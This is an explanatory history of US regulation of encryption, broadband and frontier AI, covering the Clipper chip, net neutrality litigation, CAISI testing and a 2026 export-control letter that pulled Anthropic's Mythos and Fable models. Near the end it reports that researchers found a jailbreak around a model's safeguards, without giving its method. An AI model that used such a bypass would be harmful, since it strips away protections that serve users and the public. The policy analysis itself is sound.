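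The act gave the Bureau legal authority, but the expertise stayed at the NSA. In 1989 the Bureau, by then called the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed an agreement with the NSA that set up a joint technical working group. EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a privacy group's account, calls the agreement an attempt to return the authority to the NSA. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that talks between the two staffs could delay or block a NIST standard without public notice, though both agencies disputed that. The next major standard used a secret NSA cipher, which supported the critics' view.

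### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone that would encrypt calls with DES. Officials worried that cheap secure telephones would make wiretaps useless, and in April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an alternative, the Clipper chip.

Each chip had its own permanent key, and the government kept a copy in two halves at two agencies. For every call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary key to scramble the conversation. The chip also sent that temporary key over the line, encrypted with its permanent key. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could collect both halves, rebuild the permanent key, recover the temporary one and listen. Supporters thought this gave the public strong encryption without giving criminals a safe line. Opponents did not trust the government to hold the keys, and outside experts couldn't examine the cipher because it was secret.

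NIST adopted the standard in February 1994, although almost every written comment it received opposed the plan. Later that year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the receiving chip checked the data meant for the police with a code of only 16 bits. A caller could therefore try false data until some of it passed, after about 65,000 attempts on average, and then talk without leaving the police a usable key.

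The Clipper standard was voluntary because no statute let the government require it. AT&T put the chip in its telephone, but few private customers bought the phone, and the chip was effectively abandoned by 1996.

### Encryption as a weapon

Export licensing was the government's strongest tool because it was compulsory. The NSA advised the State Department on licenses. In the early 1990s, companies could usually export encryption software easily only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. Many companies didn't want to maintain two versions of a product, so the export rule also weakened some software sold in the United States. Netscape did maintain two versions of its web browser, with 128-bit keys for Americans and 40-bit keys for foreigners. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted by the foreign version in eight days, using about 120 workstations and two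 supercomputers.

The rules treated the same code differently on paper and on disk. In 1994 the State Department told Philip Karn, an engineer, that he could export a textbook containing encryption programs, but it refused to let him export a floppy disk with the same programs. Karn sued and lost in the trial court. The statute barred judges from reviewing decisions about what belonged on the Munitions List, and according to FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999), exporters could bring almost no claim except a constitutional one. Courts therefore had little chance to hold the State Department to the words of its statute, as they did with the FCC.

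In November 1996 President Clinton moved control of nonmilitary encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which handles products with both civilian and military uses. The move addressed the complaint that web browsers were being regulated as weapons, but sellers still needed export licenses. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop systems that let police recover keys. Clinton's order said that encryption software needed control because of what it did, regardless of the information it contained. The main statute for Commerce's export controls had expired in 1994, so the president was using a 1977 law on international economic emergencies to keep the rules in force.

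### Is code speech?

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle. In June 1992 he sent it to the State Department with papers explaining it and asked whether he needed a license to publish. The department classified Snuffle as a munition, and in 1995 he sued. He argued that programmers use *source code*, the form of a program that people can understand, to exchange ideas, as mathematicians use equations, and that requiring a license to publish it was therefore a prior restraint, like the order against *The Progressive*. The government answered that it was controlling a device, because a computer could run the code.

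A trial judge ruled for Bernstein, first against the State Department's rules and then, in 1997, against the Commerce Department's. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court in San Francisco, agreed by two votes to one. It held that the rules amounted to licensing before publication, with too much discretion for officials and too little protection for applicants. But in September 1999 the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case.

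Two weeks earlier the administration had announced that it would loosen the rules. From January 2000, companies could sell encryption with keys of any length to most foreign customers after a single technical review. People could post freely available source code online if they notified the government. Sales to many foreign governments still needed a license, and embargoed countries remained off limits.

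Bernstein's victory in May probably added pressure, but the market had more to do with the change. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation had built a machine, for less than $250,000, that found a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours. A survey the next year counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, so the controls were costing American companies sales without keeping strong encryption from anyone. More than half of the House had also cosponsored a bill to relax the controls.

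The larger group of judges never decided Bernstein's case. The court sent it back after the rules changed, and a judge dismissed it in 2003 because the government was no longer threatening to enforce the rules against him. In April 2000 a different appeals court ruled in a case brought by Peter Junger, an Ohio law professor. It held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not strike anything down and returned the case to the trial court to consider the new rules.

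Courts therefore accepted that source code can be speech but left no binding appellate decision on when the government may require a license to export it. The Supreme Court never took up the question. The withdrawn opinion had covered only source code, so it would have done little for a company selling finished software, which customers run but don't read. The government kept its power to license software exports, and in 2026 it used export law against an AI model.

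## The internet and the limits of the FCC's authority, 1996–2025

In July 1997, the Clinton administration published a policy on electronic commerce that left most of the internet to business, while still restricting exports of encryption. Ira Magaziner, the White House adviser who led the work, wanted industry to lead and government rules to be few and simple. Werbach made a similar case in *Digital Tornado*, written for the FCC in 1997 and reprinted in 2020, crediting limited government intervention for much of the internet's rapid growth. But he noted that regulators had helped too. The FCC had exempted internet providers from the fees that long-distance companies paid to local telephone companies, and many states required flat monthly rates for local calls, so customers could stay online for hours.

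The 1997 policy also covered the domain name system, which matches names such as example.com to the numerical addresses computers use. Network Solutions registered names under an agreement with the National Science Foundation, and Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, managed the central records under a Defense Department contract. In 1998 the Commerce Department handed management of the system to a new private nonprofit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), but kept the right to approve changes to the master list. The department gave up that right in October 2016 by letting a contract expire, after a judge refused a request from four states to block the move.

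A website needs an entry in these records for its name to work, so Congress could have passed a law that used them to regulate the internet. It never did, and the Commerce Department's control lasted only as long as its contracts.

### One statute, two categories

Congress had taken a similar view in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which stated a policy of keeping the internet's free market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation." The act also turned the FCC's distinction between basic and enhanced services into law under new names:

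- A **telecommunications service** sells the public the transmission of information that users choose, between points they choose, without changing it.
- An **information service** offers the capability to store, retrieve, process or otherwise use information by means of telecommunications.

A company is a common carrier only to the extent that it sells telecommunications services. Title II of the Communications Act lets the FCC review common carriers' prices and forbid them to discriminate among customers. The FCC has little more than its ancillary jurisdiction over information services. The classification also affects other regulators, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no power over common carriers, and the FCC has trouble overriding state rules where it lacks authority itself.

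The categories were easy to apply to a household with a dial-up modem. The telephone company provided a telecommunications service by carrying the call, and a separate internet provider supplied the information service. In 1998 the FCC classified DSL, a faster connection over telephone wires, as a telecommunications service when a company sold it without internet access. Cable companies then began selling the line and the internet access together.

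### Brand X and deference to agencies

In 2002 the FCC ruled that cable broadband was a single information service. Brand X, a small California internet provider, wanted the right to sell its own service over the cable companies' lines. It argued that these companies were also selling a telecommunications service and so had common carrier duties.

The case depended on what it means to "offer" something. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the Supreme Court in 2005, observed that a car dealer offers cars, not the engines inside them. Justice Antonin Scalia replied in dissent that a pizzeria that brings pizza to your house does offer delivery. The Court upheld the FCC by six votes to three, without deciding which reading was better.

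The FCC could do this because of *Chevron* deference, named after a 1984 Supreme Court case about air pollution. Where a statute was clear, courts followed it. Where it was ambiguous, they had to accept the agency's interpretation if it was reasonable, even if the judges would have chosen another. The Court reasoned that Congress had left the gap for the agency to fill, and that the agency knew more and answered to an elected president. In 2013, in another FCC case, the Court confirmed that this deference applied even to the limits of an agency's own jurisdiction.

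*Brand X* therefore allowed the FCC to change its position. A few weeks later, the agency classified telephone companies' broadband as an information service too, and began phasing out the rule that had let independent internet providers lease the companies' lines.

### Comcast and Verizon

The FCC still wanted to stop broadband companies from interfering with what their customers did online. This goal is part of *net neutrality*, the principle that a provider should treat all lawful traffic alike, without blocking or slowing some sites or selling faster delivery to others. In 2005 the FCC issued a policy statement saying that consumers were entitled to use the lawful content and applications of their choice.

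Two years later, customers discovered that Comcast was interfering with peer-to-peer programs, which let people send large files directly to one another. Comcast said it was managing scarce capacity. The FCC found that Comcast could have managed capacity without singling out these programs, and in 2008 ordered it to disclose how it would manage traffic instead.

In *Comcast Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington threw out the order. Comcast conceded that its service was communication by wire, which met the first condition for ancillary jurisdiction. The second condition required the FCC to connect its order to a duty that Congress had given it. The FCC relied mainly on congressional statements of policy, including the 1996 one about the internet, but the court held that policy statements alone do not create duties. Shortly before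 the ruling, Werbach (2010) had called the FCC's approach "a legal dead end" in *Off the Hook* and urged it to rely instead on Title II's rules about connecting networks to one another.

The FCC tried again in 2010, relying on a section of the 1996 act that tells it to encourage the spread of broadband. In *Verizon v. FCC* (2014), the same court agreed that this section gave the FCC some power over broadband providers. But the FCC still classified broadband as an information service, and the act forbids it to treat providers of such services as common carriers. The court found that the rules against blocking and discrimination did so by requiring providers to carry everyone's traffic, so it struck them down and kept only a disclosure requirement. Cable companies had won on similar grounds in 1979. To impose strong net neutrality rules, the FCC would have to reclassify broadband.

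### Opposite answers, both upheld

In February 2015 the FCC voted three to two to classify broadband as a telecommunications service and to ban blocking, deliberate slowing and paid priority. It also used *forbearance*, its power to waive parts of Title II, to avoid regulating broadband prices.

The appeals court upheld this order two to one in 2016, accepting the FCC's view that customers now bought broadband mainly to reach other companies' services. In 2017 the full court declined to rehear the case. Judge Brett Kavanaugh dissented, arguing that Congress had never clearly authorized such an important rule.

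Kavanaugh was relying on what lawyers now call the *major questions doctrine*, which requires an agency that claims power over a matter of vast economic and political significance to show that Congress clearly granted that power. In 2000 the Supreme Court used similar reasoning to stop the Food and Drug Administration from regulating tobacco as a drug, and it applied the doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a case about carbon emissions from power plants. Two judges who had upheld the 2015 order replied to Kavanaugh that *Brand X* had already recognized the FCC's authority to choose the category.

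After President Trump took office, the FCC voted in December 2017 to classify broadband as an information service again. It cited functions that providers performed for customers, such as looking up domain names. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the same appeals court upheld this classification too. Judge Patricia Millett agreed because *Brand X* bound her, but she thought the result no longer matched how people used broadband.

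The court had now approved opposite readings of the same statute within about three years. *Chevron* was supposed to allow this, so that elections could change policy without a new law. But it was a poor way to regulate companies that plan networks over decades, because neither set of rules was secure beyond the next election.

### Loper Bright and the Sixth Circuit

In April 2024 the FCC voted, again three to two, to return broadband to Title II. On June 28 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a fisheries case. Judges must now find the best reading of a statute themselves. They may consider an agency's views, and Congress can still expressly leave a matter to an agency's discretion, but they may no longer defer to an agency's reading just because the statute is ambiguous.

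Opponents had challenged the new FCC order in seven federal appeals courts, and a lottery sent the case to the Sixth Circuit in Cincinnati. On the day of the *Loper Bright* decision, the Sixth Circuit refused to transfer the case to the D.C. Circuit and told both sides to address the new ruling (*In re MCP No. 185*, 2024). In August it put the FCC's rules on hold, reasoning that net neutrality was probably a major question and that the act did not plainly authorize the FCC to settle it.

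The final decision, the Sixth Circuit's *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), did not rely on that doctrine. The three judges held that broadband providers sell an information service because they offer a "capability" for "retrieving" information. They reasoned that a provider offers this capability when it lets a customer retrieve a film from Netflix, even if the provider did not create or store the film. They also cited the FCC's 1980 decision to count interaction with stored data as an enhanced service. The judges did not consider themselves bound by *Brand X*, which had approved a different FCC order.

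The FCC had objected that on this reading a telephone company sells an information service too, because callers can also retrieve information. The judges answered that the statute means recorded information, not what a friend says on the phone, and that extras such as voicemail do not change the telephone company's main business. This answer is only partly convincing, because in 1998 households retrieved web pages over their telephone lines through dial-up providers, and nobody thought the telephone company was therefore selling an information service. The FCC could fairly say that broadband does the same job as those lines.

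Past practice and the statute's broad definition also supported classifying internet access as an information service, as the FCC had done for all but a few years since 1996. Congress wrote that category and the alternative, telecommunications service, when one company usually carried the call and another provided the internet, so neither fits a company that does both. Because of that poor fit, the FCC could choose between them under *Chevron*, but after *Loper Bright* judges made the choice.

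The FCC's new leadership welcomed the ruling. The public interest groups that had defended the rules announced in August 2025 that they would not appeal and would look for other federal and state remedies (Free Press' *Public-Interest Groups Decline to Seek Supreme Court Review* (2025)). Communications Daily's *Net Neutrality Advocates Saw Risks in Challenging 6th Circuit Ruling* (2025) reported that the groups also appeared to want to avoid a precedent that could block future FCC rules. A later FCC could therefore try again and hope for a different court, though courts would not defer to its reading of the law.

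The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) concludes that other agencies' specific orders may be safe if courts upheld them under *Chevron*, but that a new order is open to challenge even if it rests on a legal theory that courts once accepted. Congress could end the broadband dispute by amending the act. The House passed a bill in 2019 to restore the 2015 rules, but the Senate never voted on it.

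### The states step in

When the FCC repealed its rules in 2017, it also tried to bar states from adopting their own. The *Mozilla* court struck down that ban because the FCC had given up its Title II authority over broadband and could not override state rules in an area where it had no power to regulate. Unlike the Attleboro gap in electricity, this gap in federal authority left the states free to act.

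California passed a net neutrality law in 2018 and began enforcing it in 2021, after a judge refused the industry's request to block it. AT&T and Verizon then stopped exempting their own video apps from customers' data limits, according to *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections* (van Schewick, 2026). Van Schewick, a Stanford law professor and leading advocate of such laws, argues that they work mostly by deterrence. That makes their effect difficult to measure. Few providers have openly blocked websites since 2018, and opponents take this as a sign that the rules were unnecessary, while supporters take it as a sign that the state laws are working.

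New York went further by regulating prices. Its Affordable Broadband Act, which caps the monthly price for low-income households, took effect in January 2025 after years of industry lawsuits. The FCC had chosen not to set broadband prices when it applied Title II in 2015, and the industry could have cited that decision against New York's stricter law. By defeating Title II, the industry avoided federal regulation but lost that argument.

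The Trump administration has since tried to limit state broadband rules through federal grants. In 2021 Congress gave NTIA, the Commerce Department office that manages federal radio frequencies, a program of roughly $42 billion to extend broadband. Under terms the agency revised in November 2025, a state that takes the money must promise not to enforce net neutrality or price rules against companies that receive it. The promise covers a company's service throughout the state, including mobile, and van Schewick calculates that it would bind California for 14 years. About 69 percent of California's money would go to five national companies, including Comcast, AT&T and Verizon.

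NTIA told the companies in *BEAD Subgrantees Protect Your Rights* (2026) that they could enforce this promise as a contractual right. New York's broadband office maintains that all providers must still obey the state's price law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA to BEAD Winners*. California accepted $1.4 billion in November 2026 while challenging the conditions (Johnson 2026, *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*). Unlike the NIH's conditions on recombinant DNA research, which restricted the laboratories it paid, these conditions restrict a state's power to enforce its own laws.

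In 2026 a cable trade group argued that the FCC could still stop states from regulating broadband prices (Law360's *Cable Biz Insists FCC Can Preempt Broadband Rate Regs*). This dispute also matters for the role President Trump has assigned the FCC in overriding state AI laws.

### The FTC and the common carrier exemption

The FTC comes closest to being a general regulator of the internet. Congress created it in 1914 to stop unfair competition and added unfair or deceptive practices to its mandate in 1938. It can act against almost any business, whatever technology the business uses, except those its statute exempts, including banks and common carriers.

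The common carrier exemption led to a long case about mobile data. In 2014 the FTC sued AT&T for slowing down customers who had paid for unlimited data. AT&T argued that it was a common carrier because it sold telephone service, so the FTC had no authority over any part of its business. A trial judge rejected this argument in 2015 (Eisenach and Gotts, *Looking Ahead*, 2015). Three appeals judges accepted it the next year, in a ruling that would have let a company escape the FTC by buying a small telephone business. In 2018 a larger panel of appeals judges ruled that the exemption covers only a company's common carrier services, and AT&T paid $60 million to settle the following year.

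The FCC therefore moved broadband in and out of the FTC's jurisdiction by reclassifying it. The 2015 order removed it, the 2017 repeal returned it, and the Sixth Circuit's decision left it under the FTC's jurisdiction.

If an internet provider slows down a rival's video service after promising to treat all video alike, the FTC can sue it for deception. The FCC therefore kept a disclosure rule when it repealed its other net neutrality rules in 2017. But if the provider had openly reserved the right to slow the video, the FTC would have to prove that the practice was unfair or broke the antitrust laws, and it could usually act only after the harm was done.

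Eisenach, an economist, and Gotts, an antitrust lawyer, see advantages in this approach. The FTC learns from each case, and its remedies usually bind particular companies for five or ten years, whereas a general rule may outlive the market it was written for. The approach has worked less well for privacy, because Congress has never passed a general privacy law for the FTC to enforce. The agency has mostly held companies to their own promises. Its largest privacy penalty, $5 billion from Facebook in 2019, was for violating an earlier settlement.

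Other agencies regulate online activity in the fields they already oversaw. The Drug Enforcement Administration enforces a 2008 law against websites that sell controlled drugs without a valid prescription. The Securities and Exchange Commission treats an investment sold online much like one sold by a broker. Under a 2006 law, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve require banks and card networks to block payments to illegal gambling sites. This regulation by use works best where an online activity has an older equivalent. No agency had jurisdiction over newer matters such as how a social network ranks posts. Section 230 of the Communications Act, which Congress added in 1996, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users publish.

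### Two bills for a platform commission

Senator Michael Bennet of Colorado proposed an agency for online services outside the FCC's authority in 2022 and introduced a revised Digital Platform Commission Act in 2023. It would have created a five-member commission to regulate services that connect users with one another or with sellers. A council of outside experts would have proposed technical standards and codes of conduct. The commission could also have designated the largest platforms as "systemically important" and applied stricter rules to them. The 2023 version also covered services that offer content generated mainly by algorithms, which would have included many AI systems.

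In July 2023 Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, introduced the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act. Its five-member commission would have been closer to the radio commission of 1927, because the largest platforms would have needed a federal license, which the commission could revoke for repeated, serious misconduct. The bill would also have restricted how platforms used personal data, stopped dominant ones from favoring their own products, and required platforms to explain why they removed users' posts and to hear appeals.

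Bennet's bill would have covered a wide range of platforms, with extra duties for the most important ones. Warren and Graham's bill would have required a license based on size, measured by users and by the company's value or sales, so a small service with the same features would not have needed one. A size threshold limits the agency's workload but misses a small company that does something dangerous.

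Neither bill got a committee vote. The large platforms had the money to lobby against them, and some critics of the platforms thought the FTC could regulate the companies if Congress gave it more power. Democrats mostly complained about monopoly, privacy and harmful content, while many Republicans thought platforms removed too much conservative speech. Each party also had reason to worry that the other could use a strong commission for its own aims after winning an election.

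Bills with more support also failed, which suggests that the design of the two commissions was not the only obstacle. In 2022 a bill to stop the largest platforms from favoring their own products cleared a Senate committee 16–6, and a general privacy bill cleared a House committee 53–2, but neither reached a floor vote. California's leaders objected to the privacy bill because it would have overridden much of their state's privacy law.

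A licensing commission would also have faced constitutional problems that the radio commission mostly escaped. Courts let the government license broadcasters partly because frequencies were scarce. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court refused to extend that reasoning to the internet, where anyone could publish, and struck down a ban on indecent material that minors might see. In 2024 the Court said that a platform's choices about which posts to show can be protected speech. Congress could still have regulated privacy or competition, but a commission that licensed platforms would have found it hard to stay out of their decisions about speech.

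## Frontier AI under existing laws, 2023–2026

On October 30, 2023, three months after Warren and Graham proposed to license the largest platforms, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. An executive order tells federal agencies how to use their existing powers but cannot give them new ones. Congress had passed no law on the most capable AI systems, known as *frontier models*, so any duty the order placed on a private company had to rest on an older statute. Biden chose the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies about industries important to national defense.

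### Reports under a 1950 law

Biden's order required a developer to report to the Commerce Department if it trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A company with 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would cross that threshold in about 116 days. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, was 10^23, which the same chips would reach in under three hours.

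A company above the threshold had to report its training plans, its safety test results, and how it protected the model's *weights*. These are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report as well. None of them needed permission to train or release a model.

A company could calculate in advance whether the rule would apply to it. But the amount of computation is only a rough measure of what a model can do, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount. Critics also argued that Congress wrote the 1950 act to mobilize factories for war, not to supervise software.

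No court settled that question. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), before the department had finished the rule. The only compulsory federal reporting on frontier models had lasted less than fifteen months.

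### Testing by agreement

One part of Biden's program survived. In November 2023, the Commerce Department had set up an AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that once issued the DES cipher. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their major models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

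The center continued testing under its new name. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, as Fortune (2026) reported when Google, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is the official description of the center, under the name it received in the fall of 2026. According to it, the center is responsible for making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified tests for dangers such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. The center is also supposed to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. The Atomic Energy Commission had trouble combining the jobs of protecting an industry and testing its products. The center has less opportunity to abuse this combination because it grants no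 licenses.

CAISI also has little money. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, part of it a loan, and says that Britain's equivalent has almost six times as much. CAISI has roughly 30 staff. Neither developers nor other federal agencies have a legal duty to act on its findings. In documents on their mid-2026 models, OpenAI and Anthropic listed several weaknesses that the British institute had found and none from CAISI.

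Because CAISI had no statute of its own, it was also exposed to intervention by the White House. Transformer reported that in April 2026 the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. The ban may not have covered foreign models, since the center's page still lists an assessment of a model that a Chinese company released that month.

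### The order against state AI laws

While the federal government relied on agreements, several states were passing AI laws with penalties. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365 to curb these laws. The law firm McDermott's summary, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, describes the order's two main tools: a Justice Department task force to sue states, and conditions on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. That funding included part of the broadband program that NTIA was already using against state net neutrality rules.

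The order also assigned tasks to two independent commissions. The chairman of the FCC was to begin a proceeding on a national standard for AI model reporting and disclosure that would override conflicting state laws. The FTC was to issue a policy statement explaining when a state law that makes a company alter a model's truthful output conflicts with the federal ban on deception.

Both assignments are hard to fit within the agencies' statutes. The Communications Act does not mention AI models. If the FCC claimed ancillary jurisdiction because people reach the models online, it would face the same objection that defeated it in *Comcast*. Without that jurisdiction, the FCC would find it hard to displace state laws under *Mozilla*.

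The FTC clearly has jurisdiction over companies that sell AI, so it can sue a developer that lies about its product. But a policy statement is only the agency's reading of its law, and it does not bind states or courts. The theory that a state-required correction makes a model's output deceptive is also doubtful. If a state requires a company to correct a hiring model that unfairly rejects older applicants, the corrected score deceives nobody as long as the company explains what the score means. After *Loper Bright*, judges would decide for themselves whether such a correction is deceptive.

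### The government as a customer

The executive branch has stronger legal authority to set terms for the AI it buys than to regulate AI. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met "unbiased AI principles" of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Like President Johnson's 1968 order on ASCII, Trump's order left companies free to sell other products to everyone else.

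The Pentagon used its position as a customer more aggressively. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, refused any restrictions. In early 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. Congress had written the laws behind such designations mostly to prevent foreign sabotage of military equipment. Hegseth also announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with the department, so Anthropic risked losing private customers too.

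Anthropic sued over two parallel designations under different laws, with conflicting results. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

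Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic throughout. In the weeks between the two rulings, Gold reported for CNN, in *'It feels like early COVID'*, that Anthropic was cooperating closely with the White House and that Trump had recently said he no longer saw the company as a national security threat.

### Who should test the models?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release publicly. The administration had no procedure for such a model, and its officials disagreed about who should write one.

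The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes three factions. Commerce officials wanted CAISI to keep testing models by agreement. National security officials wanted intelligence agencies to test them, and the Office of the National Cyber Director proposed a large evaluation center under the director of national intelligence. Aides close to the industry feared that any formal review would slow American companies.

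The Commerce officials argued that companies would stop volunteering their models if intelligence agencies ran the tests, and that other countries would see the results as a weapon. Their opponents could reasonably answer that judging how much harm a model like Mythos could do requires people who know how governments break into computers. CNN's sources objected that if the National Security Agency (NSA) did the testing, its rules on sensitive information would complicate the work.

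CAISI's role shrank while they argued. It had announced its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on May 5. Within days, the White House told it to delete the announcement, which officials said would conflict with a coming executive order. According to CNN, the center also had to stop communicating with the public and stay out of meetings with other agencies.

In May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the review under consideration to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. A draft of the order would have given CAISI a formal mandate and required reports from the developers of the most powerful systems. Trump canceled the signing on May 21, saying the order could weaken America's advantage. He signed a new one less than two weeks later, on June 2 (O'Brien 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). CSIS, a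 Washington think tank, called the earlier interest in licensing "a brief flirtation" in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

The final text of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) cites no particular statute, only the president's authority under the Constitution and the laws in general. Most of it concerns computer security.

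| Section | Who acts | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2(a)–(b) | Committee on National Security Systems; Department of War | Give priority to defending national security and military systems |
| 2(c) | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Issue binding directives for civilian agencies; help states, hospitals, banks and utilities get defensive tools |
| 2(d) | Treasury, with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA | Form a clearinghouse with companies to find software flaws and distribute patches |
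| 2(e)–(f) | White House budget office; federal personnel office | Look for grant money for AI that detects flaws; expand hiring of security specialists |
| 3(a) | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with the NSA director deciding | Build a classified test of models' hacking ability and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" |
| 3(b) | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Design a voluntary framework for early government access |
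| 4 | Attorney General | Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers |

The agencies had 30 days for most of section 2 and 60 days for section 3. The order provided no funding, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse.

Section 3 settled much of the dispute over testing in the NSA's favor. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and, as appropriate, War Department officials. Commerce isn't on that list. The agencies designing the framework must consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST, but the order never mentions CAISI.

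The test also differs from the one in Biden's order. A developer could work out for itself whether it had used 10^26 operations, but the new threshold depends on a classified assessment that the government shares "as appropriate." The new threshold is based only on hacking ability, so a model would not be covered for being able to help someone make a dangerous virus.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality and intellectual property, and help choose the trusted partners that will get the model early. The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to those other trusted partners, which would normally happen before public release. News reports often describe the access simply as a review before public release.

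Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* credits this clause to David Sacks, the administration's leading AI adviser, who thought licensing would let the biggest companies capture their regulator. The clause limits only what section 3 authorizes, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have by law, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted in its WSGR Data Advisor (2026) that the clause did not address export controls and that a covered model would be a strong candidate for them.

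### The letter of June 12

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department required a license for two AI models. Anthropic had just released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version for the general public with stronger safeguards. Security researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reportedly found a *jailbreak*, a way around those safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. The administration asked Anthropic to hold back the models and, by its own account, the company refused.

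At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick that required it to get a license before providing either model to any foreign person, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which customers were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

Lutnick did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did four days later. The legal argument starts with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require licenses for goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The department usually does this by publishing a rule, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular transaction now needs a license. Under the *deemed export* rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts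 as exporting it to that person's country. If letting a foreigner use Fable releases technology, then letting a German student in Boston use it is an export to Germany.

The last step is the weakest. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the student sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. In 2016 the department explained that potential access to technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Its deemed export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, although a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

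The government's best reply is that a rival can use *distillation*, sending a model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic had itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But distillation resembles reconstructing source code, which the rules do not treat as a release. Both are laborious ways of recovering something the user was never given.

The provisions cited in the letter also fit poorly. One covers military intelligence uses by specific countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to all foreigners, and Lutnick did not explain which military use he had in mind. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It fits the models better, but it does not make using them an export.

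In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the framework plausible on its face, depending on what the department meant to control. The weights are technology in the ordinary sense, but they never left Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would have mainly affected the company's foreign staff, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem. Particular answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might also count as technology, though the letter named the models and not their answers. If the department meant to control all foreign use, it had to argue that only a complete ban would prevent the dangerous answers. Rozenshtein also noted that the House had voted in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

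The order was also the first such letter to cut off every foreigner in the world. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has sent these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers.

### Was the jailbreak dangerous?

Sacks, who had by then left his White House job, wrote that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed a few minor software flaws that the government already knew about, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other public models could find them too. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, gives a third account, based on a single source, that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic denied that anyone had raised this with it.

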